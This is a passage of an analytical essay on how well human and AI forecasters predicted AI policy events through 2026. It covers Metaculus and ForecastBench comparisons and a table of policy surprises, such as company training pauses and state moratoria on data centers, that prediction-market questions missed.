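Participants in the 2023 workshop underestimated both the technology and one mild response to it. They gave a 45% chance that openly available models would match GPT-4 by 2027, which happened well before the deadline, and a 15% chance to the reporting rule. Their 10% chance for a stricter response, limits on computation, looks sensible or even a little high.

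The tournament also gives reason not to rank long-range forecasters by their short-range scores, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100. Predicting this year's bills well doesn't show that someone's estimate of a treaty in 2040 is better than anyone else's.

### The AI forecasters

In 2026, AI programs became about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The humans won by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still each beat every bot.

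The accuracy of AI forecasts depends on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

People had also underestimated this progress. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the site's summer tournament, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that a bot was leading on August 20, and AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second. The 15% forecast therefore scores 0.72, the same as the workshop's forecast on reporting.

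ForecastBench's results looked similar at first. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one system had ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from markets. The institute acknowledged that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus then pointed out that most entrants see the market's price before they answer. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price would have, and none did clearly better after correcting for the number of entries. Without the price, ForecastBench's own baseline models did little better than always answering 50%.

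#### Few tests on rare policy events

Metaculus' spring comparison used 99 questions on subjects including politics and law. All were about events due within a few months, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March 15. Only 63 had a yes-or-no answer, and the bots did slightly worse on those than on questions about quantities. Even if all 63 had concerned events with a 3% chance, only about two would have happened, too few to show whether a bot assigns a 1% chance to events that should get 5%.

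Metaculus tells its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters lean toward the status quo. This is good advice for most questions, and following it would have produced accurate forecasts on nearly every pause question through 2025, but it would have been bad advice in June 2026.

Dominus also found that forecasters improved on the market price most when it was near 50%, and least when the market was almost certain. If that holds for pause questions, AI forecasters currently add the least when the crowd's price is low, which is when it most needs checking.

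Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) begins a closer test by comparing forecasts from three AI systems with those of experts and Metaculus users on US political events. The experts answered only six of the questions, and the forecasts were made in different weeks, so the later forecasters had more news to work with.

In July two AI forecasters estimated the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Astral Codex Ten doubted that the systems' skill extended to events this unusual, but admitted that it was awkward to reject the first answer it disliked. If no treaty comes, the forecasts will receive Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0005, too close to show which estimate was better.

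### Wrong probabilities and wrong questions

Several of the surprises of 2026 involved events that forecasters were never scored on, because question writers had asked about related events instead. This is a different failure from a forecaster giving a low probability to something that then happens.

| What happened in 2026 | Closest forecast | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US order cuts off foreign users of two Claude models | Expert panel, 50% by 2030, on restricting a model's *initial* release | The question excluded models already released |
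| OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6's release at the government's request | The same expert forecast | A request may not count as a restriction |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Kalshi, 10% in June | The probability looks too low |
| New York pauses permits for large data centers | Polymarket, 93% in May; Kalshi, 54% in June | Both contracts require a bill, and the governor used an order |
| Texas suspends approvals for data centers | The same Polymarket and Kalshi contracts | Again there was no bill |
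| AI companies halt cryptography research after an NSA request | Kalshi, 10% in June | It is unclear whether the contract covers this |

A case similar to New York's followed in Texas within months. Hawking (2026) reports in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* that Governor Greg Abbott announced a moratorium on data-center approvals in September, during his reelection campaign, and lifted it in November after losing. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had forecast on her campaign website that he would probably lift it right after the election. She had also promised a moratorium, but she takes office in January, after both contracts expire.

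In November, voters in ten states also backed local ballot measures restricting data centers, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). As with the county pauses, it is debatable whether any of these measures would count as "a bill" on Polymarket.

For five of the year's six surprises, the available questions either excluded what happened or left unclear whether it counted. The sixth, the company pauses, seems to have come mainly from a wrong probability, though one event can't prove that the 10% forecast was wrong.

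Even with better questions, forecasters would not have expected all of these events. The expert panel's forecast implied only about a 10% chance of a restriction on an initial release by the end of 2026. If someone had asked in May about an order covering released models, forecasters would probably have given too low a probability. They might well have answered 10% or less, which would have scored 0.81 or worse in June. They might also have underestimated the chance of the cryptography halt, which few people outside the companies could have foreseen.

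The data-center moratoria are different because traders had come to expect them by May. If Polymarket reads its rules strictly and no qualifying bill becomes law by December 31, the contract will resolve No. The May price of 93% will then score 0.86, and the March price of 25.5% will score 0.07.
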